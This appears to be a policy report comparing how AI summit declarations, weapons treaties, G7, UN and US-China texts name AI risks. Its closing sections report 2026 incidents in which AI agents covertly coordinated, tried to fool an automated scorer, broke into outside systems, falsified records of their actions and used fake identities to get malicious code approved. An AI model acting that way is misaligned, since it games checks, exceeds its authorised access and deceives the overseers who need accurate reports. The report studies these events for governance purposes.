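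Under this clause, a laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government that stored tonnes of it for use in missiles would break the treaty. A government would also break the treaty if it used an AI model to design a new virus as a weapon, although no diplomat in 1972 had such a model in mind. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, because the intended use decides whether an agent is legal.

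The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses both intended purpose and lists of chemicals to decide what it covers. It defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, that someone intends for a prohibited purpose. Three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check. The strictest schedule includes the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on that schedule, for purposes such as medical research.

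The ban also covers chemicals that aren't on the schedules. Chlorine is unlisted because industry needs so much of it, but a bomb filled with chlorine is still a chemical weapon. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, with a nerve agent from a group known as Novichok. These agents weren't on the schedules either, but the treaty's general definition already covered the attack. The parties agreed to add Novichok agents to the strictest schedule in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June, more than two years after the poisoning.

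A general clause is therefore stronger than a list when an opponent can change the harmful thing faster than governments can update the list. But it works only if it states clearly what is forbidden and someone can check whether states comply. The Biological Weapons Convention is clear about what it forbids but provides little means of checking compliance. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Talks on adding a system of checks collapsed in 2001.

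A list is better when the harm doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A CFC molecule damages the ozone layer whether it comes from a hospital refrigerator or a can of hairspray, so a ban by purpose would achieve little. A list is also easier for customs officers to apply, because they can look up a chemical's name without having to work out what the importer intends to do with it.

The general wording in AI declarations differs from a general purpose clause, which defines an act and forbids it. The Seoul ministers wrote of guarding against the "full spectrum of AI risks" without doing either. Their paragraph on weapons, which cites the chemical and biological weapons conventions, comes closer. It doesn't list particular poisons, germs or AI models, so it could cover types that don't yet exist, but it creates no new duty.

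A purpose clause is poorly suited to loss of control, which is usually unintended. A developer whose model copied itself to another server could truthfully say that it built the model for peaceful purposes. To cover this risk, governments would probably have to describe what a model can do or tends to do, as the Seoul ministers did, and keep that description up to date.

### How the AI summits compare

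The table sets the summit declarations beside these other texts. It treats the two weapons conventions separately because they differ so much on inspection.

| Text | Who writes it | Who approves it | Does the wording trigger duties? | How is it updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Scientists | Governments, line by line | No | New assessment about every five to seven years |
| Climate conference decision | Host and negotiators | All parties, by consensus | Weakly, mostly through national climate plans | New decisions at yearly conferences, while older ones remain |
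| Montreal Protocol annexes | Governments, with advice from expert panels | The parties, with ratification for new substances | Yes: dated limits, reporting and trade rules | Quick adjustments for listed substances, slower amendments for new ones |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments | States that join | Yes: a ban, but no inspectors | The purpose clause covers new agents, and review conferences confirm how it applies |
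| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments | States that join | Yes: a ban, with declarations and inspections | The definition covers new agents, and parties can revise the schedules |
| AI summit declaration | Host, with comments from other governments | Any government that chooses to endorse it | No | A new text at each summit, with no duty to keep earlier wording |

The last column matters more than it may seem. Countries at Antalya couldn't agree on fossil fuels, but the Dubai decision still stands, so supporters of the transition can keep citing it. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations haven't been withdrawn either, but they belong to no continuing legal process, and the New Delhi endorsers could ignore them without breaking a rule.

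These agreements would be difficult to copy for AI, partly because AI risk has fewer agreed measurements. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No instrument can detect from outside that a company has trained a model that could help a weapon-maker. Evaluators have to test the model itself, and the safety institutes' joint tests showed how uncertain the results can be.

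Dangerous AI capabilities are also harder to separate from useful ones. Manufacturers could replace a CFC with another coolant and still sell refrigerators, but a model's ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. AI is more like biology than refrigeration in this respect, so a clause based on purpose may suit misuse better than a list of forbidden abilities.

AI also changes much faster. The ozone treaty took a little over eight years to go from its first limits on CFCs to an almost complete phase-out in industrialised countries, which was quick for diplomacy. Eight years before the New Delhi summit, OpenAI hadn't yet released its first GPT model. A review every four years would miss several generations of AI systems, and a fixed list of risks would soon have gaps. A list based on the Bletchley Declaration, for instance, would have left out automated AI research,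 which several companies now track.

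## Do other diplomatic talks name the risks that the summits dropped?

In other diplomatic texts, governments have named nearly all the risks missing from the summit declarations, sometimes more precisely than at any AI summit. Most of that wording dates from 2023 and 2024. When the G7 leaders and the US and Chinese governments wrote about AI again in 2026, they were much vaguer, although far fewer governments had to agree than at the New Delhi summit.

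### What governments agreed before Paris

The most detailed list came from the Group of Seven (G7), which consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU also taking part. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a set of voluntary rules for organisations that develop advanced AI. In it, the governments asked developers to test their systems for these risks, "as appropriate":

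- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a system could make it easier for people, including non-state actors, to develop or use one;
- cyberattacks, where a system could find and exploit weaknesses in software;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- bias, disinformation and violations of privacy;
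- a single event that sets off a chain reaction and harms an entire city or community.

Unlike any summit declaration, the code is "specific" on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Within days, all seven G7 countries and the EU endorsed the vaguer Bletchley text along with 21 other countries. The size of the larger group may partly explain the difference, and the intended readers may too. The G7 was writing instructions for developers, and testers need to know which risks to look for.

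The 193 member states of the UN General Assembly adopted their first resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In it, members said that improper or malicious design and use of AI could reinforce bias, lead to discrimination, undermine information integrity and interfere with people's privacy. They also mentioned accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", without saying what those actors might do. The resolution covers only the "non-military domain" and doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. It is clearer about everyday harms than the New Delhi declaration, although more than twice as many governments let it pass.

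The United States and China held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, and each side then published its own account. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no major agreement and was mostly about getting the two sides to talk.

Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MIRI, a research institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, cites press coverage of this agreement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

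The sentence is hard to grade. The presidents named what they wanted to protect but not what threatened it, and "information integrity" in the Paris statement counts only as a "domain" for the same reason. But the threat here can hardly be anything except a machine that makes the decision, so "specific" fits better. The promise was also easy to make. The United States had published the same policy in 2022, there was no sign that either government wanted to let a machine launch its missiles, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance.

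### Military AI: more detail, fewer endorsers

The Paris statement covers only civil AI, but governments discuss military uses at a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. They warned that armed forces may cause accidental harm if they adopt AI without enough research and testing, but may fall behind if they adopt it too slowly.

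In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action. It names the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and lists causes such as design flaws, biased data and malicious use. It also seeks to prevent AI from helping states or non-state actors spread weapons of mass destruction, whereas the ministers at the AI Seoul Summit mentioned only non-state actors. The blueprint calls for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the blueprint, while China attended the talks but did not endorse it.

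The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026, the same month as the New Delhi summit. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed its text, including Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, while the United States and China declined. The endorsers affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. These are mostly remedies rather than risks, so this report rates military use as "domain" here, a step lower than in the blueprint.

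The military series therefore lost endorsers while the AI summits gained them. The blueprint had stronger wording and attracted 26 more governments, so the loss is not good evidence that strong wording drives governments away. Poor relations between Washington and European governments in early 2026 may have mattered at least as much as the wording.

A much larger group of states had already named similar dangers in December 2023, when 152 members of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. They expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of such weapons to non-state actors. Russia and India voted against the resolution, and China abstained. The Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, so the objectors couldn't remove these concerns from the text.

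### What the co-chairs heard in Geneva

The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The day before the Dialogue, UN News asked whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm, in an article reproduced in Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

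António Guterres named several specific risks when he opened the meeting. National Herald's *'AI at runaway speed'* reports that he warned that AI systems now make choices with less and less human oversight, that lies made with their help can be as persuasive as the truth, and that a handful of companies and countries hold most of the power. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

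Almost none of this reached the conclusions. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from ODET, the UN's office for digital technology. Countries agreed that AI's opportunities must be weighed against its "risks", that gaps in computing power and skills hold many countries back, that human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and that no government can govern AI alone. The co-chairs singled out only children for protection, from unspecified "AI-related harms". They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control in any of the four areas.

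A list of points of agreement usually leaves out whatever only some delegations raised, but the co-chairs seem to have interpreted agreement loosely when it suited them. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three academics on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, points out that the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The co-chairs still listed human rights as common ground, so they could presumably also have listed risks that only some delegations raised.

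The same commentary found that governments often called for coordination but said very little about where they would ensure that AI doesn't endanger peace or security. They spoke much more about access to the technology. Governments showed the same preference during the preparations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

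The UN Security Council took up the subject on 23 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every state, such as Resolution 1540. But it doesn't adopt what speakers say at a briefing, and either the United States or China could veto a resolution on AI.

### The G7 forgets its own code

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on AI, in which they ask finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks". They single out the financial sector, productivity and labour markets, and ask a group of cyber experts to share more information given what frontier models can now do. Jobs and cyberattack therefore count as "domain". The statement omits biological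 weapons and models that copy themselves, both of which are in the 2023 code.

Tanner and colleagues found that none of the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian mentioned the Hiroshima process. The G7 hadn't abandoned the process's code of conduct, though. Only a month earlier, its digital ministers had dealt with an update to the system companies use to report on it.

The leaders were more concerned with access. On 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this made the other members worry about their dependence on the United States. The leaders did discuss possible threats from cyberterrorism with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the published paragraph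 doesn't use the term.

Governments were more willing to describe harm in other declarations from the same G7 presidency. In a declaration on children, the leaders promised measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The national cybersecurity authorities had met in Paris on 27 May 2026 as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. Their declaration called for closer cooperation on AI-related cyber threats, according to CADE's *European Commission welcomes G7 declaration on AI and cybersecurity risks*. Both texts have a narrow subject and would be difficult to write without naming the problem.

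### One US-Chinese dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), is about developing and governing AI for the good of humanity and mentions no risks. But the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

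The two presidents met again in Washington in September. On the 25th, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The next day, China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both versions, which are otherwise almost identical. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's announcement didn't use it.

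The difference could cause confusion, since many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the American term that way might think the channel didn't cover today's models.

Both versions refer to "risks and benefits" without naming any, so they rate "general". Before the summit, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had named specific risks. He said the two sides had discussed AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), an Arabic news report. The report adds that the White House document doesn't specify which incidents count, which agencies will run the channel or how it will work.

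Experts have suggested what might count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Governments already failed to agree on thresholds for severe risk after the Seoul summit.

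On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't include details of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

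Trump and Xi made progress on a different danger when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

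It also rests on one official's account in an interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) follows his remarks with a report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi had called for joint efforts to prevent "security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. Xi's quoted words don't mention the military. Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that day that AI had "some bad elements" but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

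### Do smaller groups name more?

The table grades the clearest danger in each text. It leaves out Bessent's remarks and the Geneva summary, which the co-chairs wrote in their own name.

| Text | Governments behind it | Clearest danger | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | 7 and the EU | Models that help to make weapons, attack software or copy themselves | Specific |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 in favour | Arms race and lower threshold for conflict | Specific |
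| First UN resolution on AI, March 2024 | 193 members, no vote | Discrimination through badly designed or misused AI | Specific |
| Military AI blueprint, September 2024 | 61 | Escalation through miscalculation | Specific |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | 2 | Nuclear decisions without human control | Specific |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | 35 | Weapons without human responsibility | Domain |
| G7 growth statement, June 2026 | 7, with 3 partners | Cyberattack and effects on jobs | Domain |
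| US-China announcements, September 2026 | 2 | Unspecified "risks" and "incidents" | General |

Group size predicts these grades poorly. Two governments produced both a specific text and the vaguest one, and 152 states named military dangers that the G7 leaders' 2026 statement doesn't mention. The G7 is the clearest test because its membership stayed the same while it dropped its wording on weapons and loss of control.

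The date fits better, since all five texts from 2023 and 2024 are specific and none of the three from 2026 is. That could reflect the change of government in Washington, but eight texts chosen for their importance can't establish a trend. There are also exceptions. Nine governments, not including the United States, named loss of control in Macron's declaration of November 2026, and the United States did join the G7 leaders' text on children.

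A group's size may still affect whether it names frontier risks. The very large groups named discrimination and arms races, but none named the risk of a model escaping human control. In the texts compared here, only groups of fewer than 30 countries have named that risk: the G7 in its code, the Bletchley and Seoul endorsers, and the nine governments in Paris.

Rivals can agree on one narrow danger. China declined to endorse the military blueprint in September 2024, but two months later it affirmed nearly the same principle on nuclear weapons with the United States, so it can't have objected to the principle itself. Endorsing the blueprint meant accepting a long document from a process that other countries had started, whereas in Lima the two presidents could agree on one sentence and leave out everything else. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends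 a similar approach for the new dialogue, in which the two sides would start with a short list of narrowly defined risks that they can treat as technical problems, and leave red lines until they trust each other more.

But two powers can also agree to say very little, as they did in September. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought that summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. A deal between two countries also commits nobody else, so it can't replace a declaration that 90 governments endorse.

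Whether a text names risks seems to depend more on its purpose than on how many governments support it. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June 2026 in favour of AI-led growth. The same number of countries had endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI. The G7 code named dangers because developers had to test for them. The incident channel also has a practical purpose, so the two governments will need to define an incident before anyone can use the channel.

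## Should a declaration name specific risks at all?

Critics objected to the Paris and New Delhi texts for different reasons. Some wanted governments to name catastrophic dangers, while others cared more about the harm AI already does. Hardly anyone argued for naming no risks, but some commentators thought that wide support and attention to access justified the loss of detail.

### Who wanted what

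Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the Paris draft's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as Transformer reported. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said the draft ignored the security risks of superintelligent systems, although the heads of leading AI companies admit that such systems could end all life on Earth. Another expert, who spoke to Transformer anonymously, wanted governments to at least declare that they would prepare for the possibility that companies would build human-level AI within a few years.

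Russell was kinder about New Delhi, but only about the fact that it produced commitments. During the summit, he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Fortune (2026). After the declaration came out, he said that "the most important thing is that there are any commitments at all", the Khaleej Times reported. Three days later in Paris, he warned policymakers of "flashing warning signals" from the latest systems, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). He had evidently not changed his mind about the danger, and valued the commitments mainly as a step towards binding law.

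Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, took nearly the opposite view of the French text. They welcomed its move away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and work. They noted that the loudest calls for safety regulation often come from large companies that would gain if rules kept smaller competitors out. They argued that AI which serves workers needs strong unions and competition law, and that governments should stop grouping all regulation under safety. They still called the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach.

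A more enthusiastic commentary from eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, described the modest Paris statement as a gain in clarity because governments had turned from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. It also praised them for naming market concentration.

Amba Kak thought the New Delhi declaration suited the AI industry and dismissed it as "another round of generic voluntary promises" that would not meaningfully protect the public. So vague wording also frustrates people who don't worry about extinction.

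*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Carnegie India, is the fullest defence of New Delhi. It argues that the summit established spreading AI to poorer populations as a legitimate aim of international cooperation that need not wait until safety has been dealt with. Singh and colleagues see the long list of endorsers, including every G7 country, China and Russia, as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation. Carnegie India was not a neutral observer, since it advised one of the summit's working groups.

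A declaration can reflect concern for poorer countries and still be specific about risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether existential risk should come first, and criticises wealthy countries for worrying about future suffering while overlooking existing suffering. But it also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the global South, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya before large language models arrived. A declaration that addressed both criticisms would name more harms than New Delhi's did.

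### A mandate for officials and a standard for critics

An official can more easily argue for money to study a danger if her minister has already endorsed a statement that names it. Critics need such statements too. Transformer showed that the Paris draft was a retreat by quoting the Bletchley endorsers on "issues of control" and the Seoul ministers on thresholds. The thresholds passage was especially useful because it set a task and a deadline.

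Tasioulas and his co-authors used the Paris statement in the same way. They doubted that the Trump administration would curb dominant technology firms, and cited the statement's clause on market concentration to show that the problem deserved attention. Although they disliked the language of AI safety, they found it helpful that governments had named a danger they cared about. A critic of the New Delhi declaration has much less to quote, because almost any policy is compatible with its phrase "potential security aspects".

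One objection is that a standard is of little use if nobody has the power to apply it. Transformer published its comparison before the Paris summit, and governments endorsed nearly the same text anyway. Officials also get their mandates mainly from their own governments. The British and American institutes, for example, kept working on weapons risks after summit declarations stopped mentioning them.

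This reply is convincing about the short term. Over time, a sentence that names a risk may become more valuable, because new ministers and members of parliament can quote it against a government that has forgotten it. The summits began too recently to show whether this happens.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

*Nature* made the best-known case against naming extreme risks in a 2023 editorial. The editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risk, quotes the editorial at some length.

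The argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms has several steps, and it can fail at any of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the common claim that such talk increases hype and investment. Even if the talk and the investment rose together, one may not have caused the other. ChatGPT could have caused both, by attracting investors and by making people worry about how fast AI was developing. And if talk of extinction did bring in more money, someone would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

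In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

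The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
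| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results pointed towards distraction. It fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger American sample. The only clear change was an increase in concern. Participants had evidently taken in the headlines, which made them think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Even so, every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

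These experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. A summit is different because delegates have limited time and a declaration has limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutional agendas, funding and regulators are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

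The summits offer mixed evidence about institutions. The ministers at Seoul wrote more about weapons and loss of control than the Bletchley endorsers had, and dropped bias and disinformation, as the distraction argument predicts. But at Paris, where the hosts dismissed existential risk as science fiction, discussion of current harms was "also notably muted", according to RUSI. At New Delhi, governments left out both catastrophic risks and current harms. If attention to catastrophic risks had been crowding out bias and privacy, those subjects should have returned once that attention faded.

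Another reason to name present harms is to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rises more when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships or mental health. Voters are not the main readers of a summit declaration, but governments that want public support for AI rules have reason to mention harms that voters recognise.

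### Lists grow old

A list of risks can mislead people once technology has changed. Officials may focus on the listed dangers and neglect new ones, and a company may claim that a danger can't be serious if governments left it out. The Seoul ministers' paragraph on loss of control already looks a little dated, because its examples don't include large numbers of AI agents secretly working together, which happened two years later.

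The ministers' general phrase about evading human oversight has lasted better than their examples, since it clearly covers a group of AI agents that hides its communications. Drafters can reduce the problem by describing the harmful result first and stating that the list of examples is incomplete, as weapons treaties do when they ban chemical and biological agents by purpose instead of relying only on a list.

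The objection that a list of risks will go out of date is also weaker for a summit declaration than for a treaty. Governments write a new declaration every year or two, so they can correct the list at the next meeting. A text that refers only to "risks" doesn't help readers identify any danger, new or old.

### What precise wording costs

The most practical objection for a host is that precise wording may drive governments away. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration but not the Paris one. Singh and colleagues regard such broad support as an achievement in itself, and it may be of some help in later talks. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet that criticises the Paris summit, notes that early nuclear diplomacy also focused on civilian benefits. A 1955 conference in Geneva brought together technical experts from rival governments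 to share knowledge, which drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a lasting forum.

But governments in 1955 were discussing a technology whose dangers everybody knew. In other AI talks, precise texts have not consistently drawn fewer signatures than vague ones. A host can also offer more than one text. At New Delhi, only twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed the charter on wider access to AI, and the main declaration took note of it. India could have offered a separate page on severe risks in the same way, without losing any signatures on the main text.

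Campos and Touzet mention a more ambitious version, in which future summits would have one track that continues the work of Bletchley on frontier AI and another where a larger group discusses AI in the public interest. The United States might stay out of the first track, though, and most leading developers are American. A precise text agreed without the American government would still be useful to other countries, but it would have less influence over the companies whose models cause the most concern.

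India may have tried something similar with the word "safety". According to Singh and colleagues, the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing AI systems in developing countries. The declaration mentions only a "Trusted AI Commons". If this is the same project, the work survived a change of name, which supports the view that the wording matters less than the tools.

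### The agents of July 2026

Five months after the New Delhi summit, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

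They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools they described as "often-unreliable". OpenAI also set limits on the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that every important removal had been mentioned.

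OpenAI's own report, released the same day, traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack. It blamed a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

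On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's agent had taken 17 unsanctioned actions in the institute's own assessment and OpenAI's agent had taken two, according to The News. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. The person refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the institute stressed that no system had escaped from its test environment and asked people to interpret the incident with caution.

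The Seoul ministers had described much of this behaviour in 2024, but the New Delhi endorsers described none of it.

### What a better text could have changed

If the New Delhi endorsers had copied the Seoul paragraph on evading oversight word for word, the attack would very likely have happened anyway. OpenAI already knew that models might behave like this, and it had signed the companies' commitments at Seoul. Its problems were in an internal research environment, where nobody acted on the warning signs.

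A declaration that made a specific request might have helped more. After the attack, METR called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally led by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Governments could have requested this in February and named a body to receive the reports. Such a request depends on naming the risk, because governments would have had to say what kind of incident they meant.

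Anthropic reviewed its past tests only after it learned of the attack on Hugging Face, and found three incidents of its own, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. If OpenAI had told other developers about the behaviour when it first appeared, Anthropic might have checked sooner.

An agreed procedure could also make outside investigations more independent. METR's team worked at OpenAI's invitation and worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting researchers in. The team acknowledged that this concern affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Investigators would have less reason to worry if companies had already promised governments to let outsiders investigate serious incidents.

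There are good reasons to doubt that this would have worked by July. A company can't report a warning sign that its staff have missed, and under a voluntary text it would decide which incidents were serious. The United States might also have refused to endorse the declaration if it had named an international body.

The summits have no body that handles incidents. In July, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood, and put the review under its own Safety and Security Committee. A coalition of AI policy groups wrote to the White House asking for an independent investigation, including whether reporting mechanisms were adequate. Members of Congress also demanded action, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

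The network of safety institutes does not seem to have had any public part in the response, and its founding text doesn't give it a role in emergencies. After the incident in its own assessment, Britain's institute notified GitHub, the software platform involved, and helped remove what the agent had left there, but it acted as a national agency.

The attack didn't immediately change the plans for the next summit either. The Swiss government presented its aims for Geneva three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and none of the priorities Swissinfo reported covered how governments should respond to such an incident.
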